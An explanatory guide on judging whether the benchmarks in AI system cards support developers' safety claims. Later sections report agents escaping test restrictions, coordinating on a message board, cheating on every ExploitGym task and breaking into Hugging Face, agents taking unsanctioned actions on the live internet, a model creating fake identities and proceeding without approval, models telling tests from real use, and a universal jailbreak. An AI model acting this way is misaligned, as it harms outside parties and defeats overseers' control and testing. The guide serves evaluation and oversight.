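# How to check which benchmarks support a model's safety claims and whether they match current risks

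## How a safety claim rests on a set of benchmarks

AI developers test their models for danger before release and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model and also reports the safety decisions that followed. Much of a card consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare different models. A model's benchmark suite is the full set of benchmarks and other standard tests that its developer reports for it. The developer bases its safety claims on this suite. These claims state that the model's risk is low, lower than before, or below a stated threshold. Anyone can read a system card, and much of the work of checking whether the tests support the claims requires no access to the model.

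### One claim, traced back

Late in 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the evidence at some length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The claim is that the model is below CB-2, and the risk in question is that someone uses the model to make a new kind of weapon. To test for that risk, a developer needs a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where the model would help. The test used here suggests that the threat is trained scientists using the model to plan work they could not plan alone, or not nearly as fast. Experts had 16 hours to complete a task with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths, both presumably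 harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders then marked the experts' reports.

No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished in time without the newer model. Anthropic concluded from results like these that the model stays under the threshold.

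A safety claim is tied to its evidence through a series of steps: the claim, the risk, the threat model, the test, the score and the conclusion. If any step fails, the claim is unsupported, even if it happens to be true. For example, if the more likely attacker is an amateur with a known recipe, a test on expert teams gives little evidence about the risk, however careful the test is. Even with the right threat model, a test of planning gives little evidence if the hard part is the laboratory work. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research group Epoch AI, raised a similar doubt about earlier tests. It found that they arguably miss important physical bottlenecks and don't give strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to build bioweapons. But weak tests don't establish safety either, and the review still considered Anthropic largely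 justified in switching on stricter precautions because the tests left the danger plausible.

A safety claim also depends on what the score reflects. The Mythos teams reported serious operational trouble, some of which may have come from the product and its tools rather than the model's limits. A feasibility score of 3 may therefore partly reflect a clumsy interface, and a better-equipped team might get more out of the same model.

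The remaining step, from score to conclusion, looks like the weakest in this case. The estimate of working time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next while feasibility stayed low, and it is unclear which of the two figures decides the outcome. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision, but he asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubts that the method will give warning before a model crosses it. An earlier LessWrong post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, made the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It says the companies publish results that often look strong, especially on biological threats, but usually do not explain why those results indicate safety. A good card, unlike one that only lists results and a verdict, specifies the result that would have led to a different decision, ideally one that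 the developer set before running the test.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking two questions of any card, both from a graduate-school journal club: what did the experiment measure, and which claims does that support? Although few people can name the capital of Laos unprompted, many more can pick it out of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both exercises test geography, but a score on the second is poor evidence of how someone would do on the first. Similarly, even a sound test of whether a model can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol does not show that the model can help someone rescue a failed experiment.

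Most of the links are assumptions, and developers often leave them unstated. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and justify them as part of any safety plan. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) goes further and proposes that outside evaluators working inside the companies organise their assessments around verifying or falsifying specific safety claims. Until these practices become normal, readers have to reconstruct the assumptions from the tests, as above.

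The threat model needs the most care in this reconstruction, because mistakes in it carry through to every later step. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) puts threat modelling at the start of test design for this reason. *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an example of a specific threat model. Mai, Gausen and colleagues worked with law enforcement and policy experts and built tests around romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. A reader can compare such a test with a police report, which is much harder to do with a test of "harmful content" in general.

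A threat model should also include how much the AI model adds to a user's ability to cause harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure this increase over what conventional tools already allow. The figure of 15 working days in the Mythos card is meant to measure it, but the figure is an estimate by graders, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams who did the same task unaided.

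Evidence from outside the benchmark suite can also undermine a claim. In the same review, Mowshowitz objects to a second decision, that Mythos 5.2 does not trigger one of Anthropic's autonomy thresholds. He cites a separate report in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster, and potentially up to 3 times faster. This estimate bears directly on the claim but does not settle it, because it concerned a different internal model, though one Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability.

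### Three kinds of test

A high score can be good or bad news, depending on the kind of test. The same card usually mixes three kinds.

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous when it tries. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the two have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In a risk assessment, high scores on these tests are a bad sign, because a model that is better at attacking software is more useful to an attacker.

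A low capability score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Anthropic learned this when the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, audited its models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) says that when the company read the final audit report, it realised it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

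A behaviour test measures what a model does when it faces a harmful request, a tempting shortcut or a sensitive situation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a typical set of these tests on topics such as child exploitation and self-harm. The set includes clear violations of the company's usage policy, ambiguous cases and long conversations. AI models grade the answers, and people review some of the grading. Developers treat a high refusal score on the clear violations as a good result.

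A model can score well on a safety benchmark without giving useful answers. In 2023 Anthropic ran BBQ, a benchmark for social bias that scores models from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Some of its models scored 0, and the team was optimistic until one of BBQ's developers, who worked at the company, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions. The models were not answering them, so their scores showed no bias. Refusal rates have the same weakness, because a model that refuses every request also refuses all the harmful ones. A model card that reports refusals of harmful requests should therefore also report how often the model refuses harmless ones.

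A safeguard test covers the whole product, including filters outside the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 show why such tests need their own category. They share the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mostly in biology and cybersecurity. A test of the underlying model's capabilities therefore applies to both, but a test of Fable's filters gives no assurance about Mythos.

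A good safeguard catches most harmful requests and blocks few legitimate ones, so a single figure is rarely enough to judge it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newest cyber safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer legitimate requests than before. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through. Anthropic also attributes part of the drop to a looser policy, which now lets people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them.

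A developer can use these tests to argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that it will not, or that the product will stop it. A reader should check that the test fits the argument. For example, a 99% refusal rate is not evidence that a model lacks an ability, nor is a low score on a hacking test evidence that the product's filters work. As models improve, the argument that they cannot cause harm weakens, and safety claims depend more on the other two.

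The sources use the term "safety evaluation" inconsistently, which can hide the difference. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not for tests of its capabilities. Elsewhere, "safety evaluation" covers all three kinds.

### Why a suite ages and why developers keep using it

A benchmark suite that supported last year's safety claim may not support this year's. As models improve, nearly all of them eventually pass a given test, which then no longer distinguishes between them. Test questions also leak into training data, especially those from popular benchmarks. Anthropic made this point in 2023 about MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and compared the problem to students seeing the questions before an exam. Newer models can also detect that a test environment is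 staged when earlier models did not.

People also keep finding new uses for models, some of them criminal, and models fail in ways that nobody wrote a test for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes automated auditors that search for misbehaviour by changing tasks and watching how the model responds. They found models using other people's credentials to finish a job, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When such a finding exposes a gap in the suite, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a fixed test for it. This is sensible, and it means that part of any suite tests for failures that somebody has already noticed.

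Developers still rely on benchmarks partly because the alternatives are slow or costly. Paying people to converse with two models and pick the better answer is expensive, and the results vary with who the people are. Expert exercises like the one for Mythos 5.2 take days of specialists' time. Once a benchmark works, developers can rerun it on every new version. This matters to those who test throughout training and not only before launch, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes. But a benchmark can take a lot of work to set up. BBQ took its developers about two person-years to build, and one of Anthropic's best engineers needed an uninterrupted week to implement and test it.

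Benchmarks are also good at showing when a new version of a model has become worse. If the tasks and scoring stay fixed, a drop from one version to the next probably reflects a real decline, even when nobody is sure what the absolute score means. OpenAI uses its fixed tests to track known problems across generations of models. Anthropic also compares versions in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, where it calls the model well aligned, with an overall rate of misaligned behaviour comparably low to that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. The card also reports some increases in misaligned behaviour, which a reader who looked only at the overall rate would miss.

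Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Anthropic found that trivial formatting changes to MMLU, such as labeling the options (1) instead of (A), could change accuracy by about 5%. It also found that laboratories ran the benchmark in different ways, some of them known to raise scores.

### What the International AI Safety Report makes of testing

The broadest assessment of the evidence is the second *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. It concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

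The report also calls AI performance "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at others that look simpler. This makes both success and failure on a benchmark weaker evidence of how a system will do on other tasks.

In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would give such help, but the companies had to base their safety claims on something else. Bad results can still be informative, since completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but good results need more support than they used to.

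None of this is an argument for ignoring scores. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls evaluations the best tool available for assessing risk while granting that they give no perfect answer to how safe a model is. OpenAI, for its part, calls its own tests proxies and bases decisions about training and release on much more than fixed-test scores. Anthropic's formulation of November 2026 is the one to keep in mind when opening a system card: a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Finding out how sound that is means asking, in this order:

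1. Which tests did the developer run, on which version of the model, and under what conditions?
2. Do they cover the misuse and the failures that people are now reporting?
3. Can each benchmark still show a difference between models?
4. Does the test resemble the way the harm happens?
5. Does the model behave in tests as it does in use?
6. What do the scores allow one to conclude about risk?
7. How does one complete system card fare under all these questions?
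8. What would remain unknown after even a careful check?

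## Listing which benchmarks were run and under what conditions

Developers rarely publish their tests in a form that is easy to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) spreads its tests over dozens of headings, and one condition that applies to nearly all of them appears only in the introduction. Copying the tests into a table, with one row each, makes them easier to check. The table below covers six of them, and "not given" means the card omits that condition.

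| Test and version | Year made | Public or private | Items | Model snapshot | Safeguards | Tools and tries | Run by | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks (harmful requests) | Not given | Private, it seems | Not given | GPT-5.5 | Offline run | Not given | OpenAI | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 Thinking |
| Virology troubleshooting | Not given | Private | 350 | GPT-5.5 | Offline run | Not given | OpenAI | Other models; median expert (22.1%) |
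| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 2024 (original) | Public, then modified | 108 | GPT-5.5 | Offline run | Not given | OpenAI | Other models; 19 PhD scientists (54%) |
| CVE-Bench 1.0 (attacks on web applications) | Not given | Public | 34 of 40 | GPT-5.5 | Offline run | No source code; average over 3 tries | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro and earlier models |
| Cyber range (attacks on a simulated network) | Not given | Private, it seems | 15 | GPT-5.5 | Offline run | At least one success in 16 tries | OpenAI | GPT-5.2-Codex, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 Thinking |
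| Expert-level cyber tasks | Not given | Private, it seems | Not given | Launch version, and one that refuses less | Filters not given | 50 million tokens per try; results for 1 and 5 tries | UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.4 and other models |

If a cell is empty, a reader can't check that condition and should trust the score a little less, though OpenAI may still have tested carefully.

### What each column is for

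The exact version of a test matters because its format can hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the card for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The card reports results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems from the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Anyone who saw only the first result would have thought o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI labels the virology test in the GPT-5.5 card "MCQ", for multiple-choice questions, which could mean either format.

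The year a benchmark was published gives a first hint of whether it has become too easy or has leaked into training data. Model cards often omit the year, so a reader may have to find it in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

Private test questions are less likely to leak than public ones, but outsiders can't inspect them. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reported a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether answering them required retrieving facts or reasoning and planning. They point out that a single sample question, censored if necessary, would have made this clear without revealing the rest of the test.

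The number of items in a benchmark determines how much a difference in scores means. On the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe answers on 92.5% of the extremism items, down from 100% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This could be 3 failures in 40 or 75 in 1,000. OpenAI notes that the declines are not statistically significant "for most categories", but without the number of items a reader can't work out whether extremism is an exception. The cyber range has 15 scenarios, so each one is worth 6.7 percentage points, and the drop from 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 73.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking is a difference of one scenario.

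If the developer ran only part of a test, the table should show this too. OpenAI left out 6 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges because it had technical trouble setting them up. That is a plausible reason, but if those six were unusually hard or easy, the score can't be compared with results on all 40.

The model snapshot is the saved version, or checkpoint, that the testers used. Before GPT-5.5's release, SecureBio tested two checkpoints that differed slightly from the public model, and it plans to repeat its tests on the final version. Results can also differ between settings of the same model. GPT-5.5 Pro is a setting in which GPT-5.5 does more computation in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, although it tests Pro separately in some cases. On a test of the unwritten laboratory knowledge needed to create biological threats, GPT-5.5 scored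 below the expert baseline of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%. Pro's score is missing from the chart and appears in the sentence underneath.

The safeguards column records whether the testers ran the model alone or the whole product. OpenAI ran its tests offline unless otherwise noted in the card, so most of the results describe the model without the product's filters, account monitoring and other defences. This probably makes behaviour test results look worse than the product's would, because those defences would catch some of the failures. Testing the model alone is the right choice for a capability test, since filters would hide what the model can do.

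A model's refusals can also hide what it is capable of. SecureBio tested with the biology filters switched off, but the model refused so often on one set of practical tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. To account for refusals, OpenAI reports two scores on the laboratory-knowledge test, one of which counts every refusal as a success. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a checkpoint that refuses less. A good card uses one of these two methods, so that readers can tell whether a low capability score means the model failed or declined.

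Who ran the test matters because outsiders have less reason to stop looking once the results are good. The most worrying safeguards result in the GPT-5.5 card comes from the UK institute, whose experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which got harmful answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks from a separate set of outside campaigns. The table should list the institute's result under the earlier configuration, and the last cell for the shipped configuration should read "not verified by the institute".

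Whether a result looks like progress depends on which models it is compared with. One of the card's tests concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads through a tool. OpenAI reports a score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, up from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 but down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. The failure rate is 3.7% for GPT-5.5, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4. Human baselines also help readers interpret a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

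### How many tries the model gets

Developers often give a model several tries at a task and count the task as solved if any try succeeds. The resulting score is usually called pass@k, where k is the number of tries. If the model succeeds on each try with probability p, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each try has about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of failing 30 times in a row, so its pass@30 is about 96%. Its pass@1 is 10%, its pass@5 is 41% and its pass@12 is 72%. A pass@30 score is therefore not comparable to a pass@1 score, even on the same tasks.

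The GPT-5.5 card reports pass@12 for OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles) and pass@1 for CVE-Bench. In the cyber range, a scenario counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. A model with a 10% chance of success per try would pass 81% of the time. GPT-5.5's combined pass rate of 93.3% is therefore the share of scenarios it can complete at least occasionally.

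The UK institute reports both kinds of score for its expert-level tasks:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 90.5% |

Someone who saw only the older model's 71.4% and the newer model's 66.7% would conclude that the older model was better at hacking.

The averages alone aren't enough to convert one kind of score into the other. If GPT-5.5 had a 66.7% chance on every task, the formula would give a pass@5 above 99%, but the institute measured 90.5%. This is probably because the model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, so extra tries don't help much with either. The missing number of items may be 21, since the two pass@5 scores match 19/21 and 15/21, and the margins of error in the card fit a set of that size.

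A similar gap appears in the results of Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.5 on 11 long hacking challenges. The model solved 7 of them at least once, but its average success rate was 26%. A developer could accurately quote the 26% to reassure readers or the 7 out of 11 to impress customers.

Whether pass@1 or pass@k matters more depends on the attacker. Pass@k is the better guide for someone who can retry unnoticed, because they need only one success. OpenAI chose pass@1 for CVE-Bench partly because defenders can detect repeated attempts more easily. The best practice is to report both figures, along with the computing budget. The UK institute allowed 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt on its narrow tasks and found that performance was still improving at that limit, so its scores are a lower bound on what the model can do.

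### Dropped and altered tests

When a developer drops a test from its suite, it stops reporting a score for that test, so readers have to look for the omission. OpenAI discloses several such changes in the GPT-5.5 card, mostly in a sentence or two each.

Two of them concern monitorability, the degree to which a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI stopped using two of these tests, Anti-scheming and Memory, because of grading problems, and intends to bring back improved versions. That is a legitimate reason, but the average OpenAI reports now covers fewer situations and isn't comparable with an average from an earlier card that included the two tests.

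OpenAI also removed two image tests, on illicit activity and attack planning, saying that its tests of disallowed content measure the same harms. This explanation is less convincing, because the card describes those tests as conversations and doesn't mention images, and none of their categories is called "attack planning". A reader can't tell whether anyone still checks how the model responds to a photograph of a building and a request to plan an attack on it.

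The change to HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, shows how much a new scoring rule can affect scores. Long answers have more chances to satisfy the graders' criteria, so OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. It also updated its implementation of the test and recomputed the scores of earlier models. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters, so the adjustment lowers its score by about 13 points, from 64.2 to 50.9, and moves it from first to last among the five models in the table. Comparing the adjusted 56.5 for GPT-5.5 with an unadjusted score from an old card would show a decline that may not exist. OpenAI handles this change well, because it explains the rule and prints both scores for every model.

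Other changes are easier to miss. OpenAI used to report results on high-school, college, and professional-level hacking puzzles, but now reports only the professional level. It did not run these puzzles on GPT-5.5 Pro because GPT-5.5 had already reached the ceiling. Before launching GPT-5.4, it had also replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder one based on whole conversations. These changes make sense for tests that had become too easy, but they interrupt the record of scores over time.

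### Comparing the card with others

A reader needs the previous card to find changes that a developer has not announced. For GPT-5.5, this is OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published seven weeks earlier. Any test in the old card but not the new one needs an explanation. For tests in both, the version, number of items and number of tries should match.

The units should match too. In the older card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy. In the newer one, it estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would. The older figure implies a violation rate of 0.0466%, so the estimated rate rose slightly. The rise may only reflect the different samples of traffic behind the two estimates, but a reader would be unlikely to notice it without subtracting the first figure from 100.

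It also helps to compare a model with more than its immediate predecessor. OpenAI highlights that GPT-5.5 gained 2.5 points over GPT-5.4 on HealthBench, but the same table shows it 1.2 points behind GPT-5, the oldest model listed. Small differences in an older model's score between cards may be innocent, since OpenAI takes its comparison values from the latest versions of earlier models.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists its cards in one place. Some updates appear as addenda to another model's card. For example, the results for GPT-6.1 Terra are in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. Cards can also change after publication, so the inventory should include the date of the version used. One day after releasing the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI added information about safeguards for developers who build on the model.

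A rival's card shows what else a developer could have tested. In Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.2, experts worked with the model, but none of the seven biological and chemical tests that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.5 involve this. Anthropic's September 2026 card also includes two cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, that are not among OpenAI's four cyber tests. The OpenAI card is several months older, which may explain the differences. A missing test is a reason to ask the developer about it, as they may have a good reason for omitting it or may have run it without reporting it.

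Anthropic's 2023 warning about comparing scores between companies still holds. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, a September post in the newsletter Free Systems, collected 22 model and system cards, which total about 476,000 words with their supporting documents. They found that laboratories often test different things, and that even when two report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Even two long cards can therefore have very few results in common. Some cards contain dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. The authors don't treat a company's own tests as a bad sign, since laboratories often introduce them when the old ones no longer capture the risks they care about.

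Companies report results differently even when they run nearly the same test. Reed and colleagues found variants of the Virology Capabilities Test in the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, and the other two companies did the reverse. Each company could have improved its card by including the kind of information a competitor had already published.

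### What developers are supposed to disclose

The most detailed standard for these reports is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which is voluntary. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before setting out its 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Most columns in the table above correspond to one or more of these criteria. Under STREAM, developers should also report a sample question and answer, the scores that would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

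STREAM requires the information to be in the report itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark doesn't count. Developers may leave out sensitive details if an independent body, such as a government institute, has seen them and confirms this in the report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM assesses the reporting, not the test, so a company could meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test.

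When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the three cards from spring 2025, they found that 16 of its 23 criteria were met, in full or in part, by at least one card. No card met the other seven. No card had a sample question, a full account of elicitation (the effort to bring out a model's full ability), or a concrete statement of what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. These were among the most detailed cards available at the time, and some other companies had published too little to assess. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections.

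The GPT-5.5 card, a year later, has some of the same gaps. Its biology section contains no sample question and describes elicitation only as "a variety of elicitation methods". OpenAI did set at least one threshold in advance, which was that a 30% jump in the biochemistry score would call for further investigation. The score rose by 1.35 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 8.29 for Pro.

The law requires less detail, at least in public. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Companies that sign the code prepare a model report for the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Companies may comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect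 on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

Outside readers can still use the code as a checklist. As CSET explains, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The GPT-5.5 card has tests relevant to the first three, but none for radiological or nuclear threats. It also has no test of how well the model can manipulate people. The closest is a test of users' emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI may have covered these gaps elsewhere, but the card gives no evidence of it.

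California's SB 53 requires large developers, those with revenues above $500 million, to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The report must cover their risk assessments and whether third parties took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that a system card containing this information is enough. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), so it applied when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

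SB 53 does not specify how detailed the disclosures must be, and an analysis for the California State Assembly calls its approach "very light-touch". A model card that omits the number of test items and the number of tries could apparently satisfy the law. Developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, but they send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services and need not publish them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law secures only "disclosure of intent", while adequate regulation would require demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that publishes a specific claim it knows to be wrong takes on some legal risk.

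## Comparing the tests with the misuse and failures now being reported

An inventory shows what a developer tested for. To judge whether those were the right things to test, a reader also needs a list of the harms people are now reporting. For each harm, the reader can look for a test in the card whose score would change if the model were prone to that harm. If there isn't one, the card gives no evidence about the harm, however good its other scores are.

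### Building the list of harms

Companies' own incident reports are usually the most detailed source, but the company decides how far the investigation goes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that take actions through tools) broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI published a 37-page report and asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A reader who relied only on the outside analysis would learn less about the weeks before the breach.

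Developers also publish threat reports on how criminals and governments misuse their products, but these cover only the misuse a developer can see. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that attackers may move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and developers would then see less of what they do. Government institutes publish results and incidents from their own tests. Public incident databases draw largely on news reports, so they include harms that no company has announced but miss those that journalists don't cover.

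Even all of these together are incomplete, so any count of incidents is a minimum until companies log them systematically. METR, which has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, wants companies to do this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The list should cover at least the twelve months before the card came out, and everything since. Each entry needs two dates: when the harm happened and when the public learned of it. The first sign of trouble in OpenAI's systems dates from 12 May 2026, but OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach only on 21 July. A safety claim that rests on another company's June card has a gap the reader should note, even though the company couldn't be faulted for not including a test based on the incident.

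Older harms stay on the list until there is evidence that they have stopped. Old evidence that a harm is rare needs more caution, because the harm may have become more common since. Writing in January 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda found little sign that AI had increased phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money, but their data came from earlier years.

Frequency and severity belong in separate columns, because ranking harms by frequency alone will drop biological weapons from the list, and ranking them by severity alone may drop fraud, which probably affects far more people. A reasonable rule is to keep every harm that could kill many people, even if no one has reported a case, and to order the rest by how many people they affect and how badly. A missing test then counts heavily against a safety claim if the harm is catastrophic or very common, but matters little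 if the harm is rare and minor.

### Agents that leave their authorised scope

The Hugging Face incident shows how easily a reader could think a suite includes a test it doesn't have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was testing several models' hacking ability, and that an internal research model not intended for release drove most of the incident. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. ExploitGym also appears in Anthropic's September card.

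OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got round both restrictions, began communicating through a message board, and then broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions, without any person directing them to do so. About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026), whose organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the incident with METR.

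ExploitGym's score would not have revealed any of this, including the break-in. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked whether an agent had the right answer but not whether it had found it in the intended way. Cheating could therefore have raised the score and made the agents look better at hacking. ExploitGym tests the ability to attack software, so a card that includes it still needs another test to show whether agents stay within their authorised scope.

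After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in production, which were absent during the incident. A card that reports this test should give both rates, because the lower one doesn't apply when the company uses the model internally without those instructions and software.

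The choice of tasks also matters. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that could not succeed by legitimate means kept trying with increasingly risky methods. A benchmark with only solvable tasks would probably miss this failure.

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem. It found that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Scientific American reports that the runs involved seven models, and that 17 of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper quoted in *Incident Report*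 (Willison, 2026).

The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not break out of anything. It had also named the networks they could attack, but it hadn't told them what uses of the open internet were allowed. OpenAI notes this as a possible contributing cause in its account of the tests. The result is therefore weaker evidence of disregard for clear limits than the Hugging Face case. The totals also don't show that Mythos 5 is eight times worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that comparison depends on how many runs each model had.

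Outside testers have seen similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI describes the findings in the model's system card, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises them. Astra attempted simulated attacks on the software supply chain, the shared components that other programs depend on. It targeted the people who maintain open-source software and created fake identities. Sometimes it asked for permission and then continued without a human's approval.

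OpenAI's own tests, reported in the same card, are more reassuring. In a new suite of alignment tests, Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The outside findings and OpenAI's could both be correct, because Astra can leave its scope less often than Sol and still do so in some tests. OpenAI's result therefore supports a claim that Astra is an improvement on Sol, but doesn't show that it reliably stays in scope. Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted the unfavourable outside findings, so the card is the better source for this part of the comparison.

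### Six harms and the tests that might register them

The table applies the same standard to six harms. Its tests come from several developers and institutes, so it shows what a reader might find in a card, not how well any one company is doing.

| Harm | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | How often and how bad | Nearest reported test | Would the test register it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
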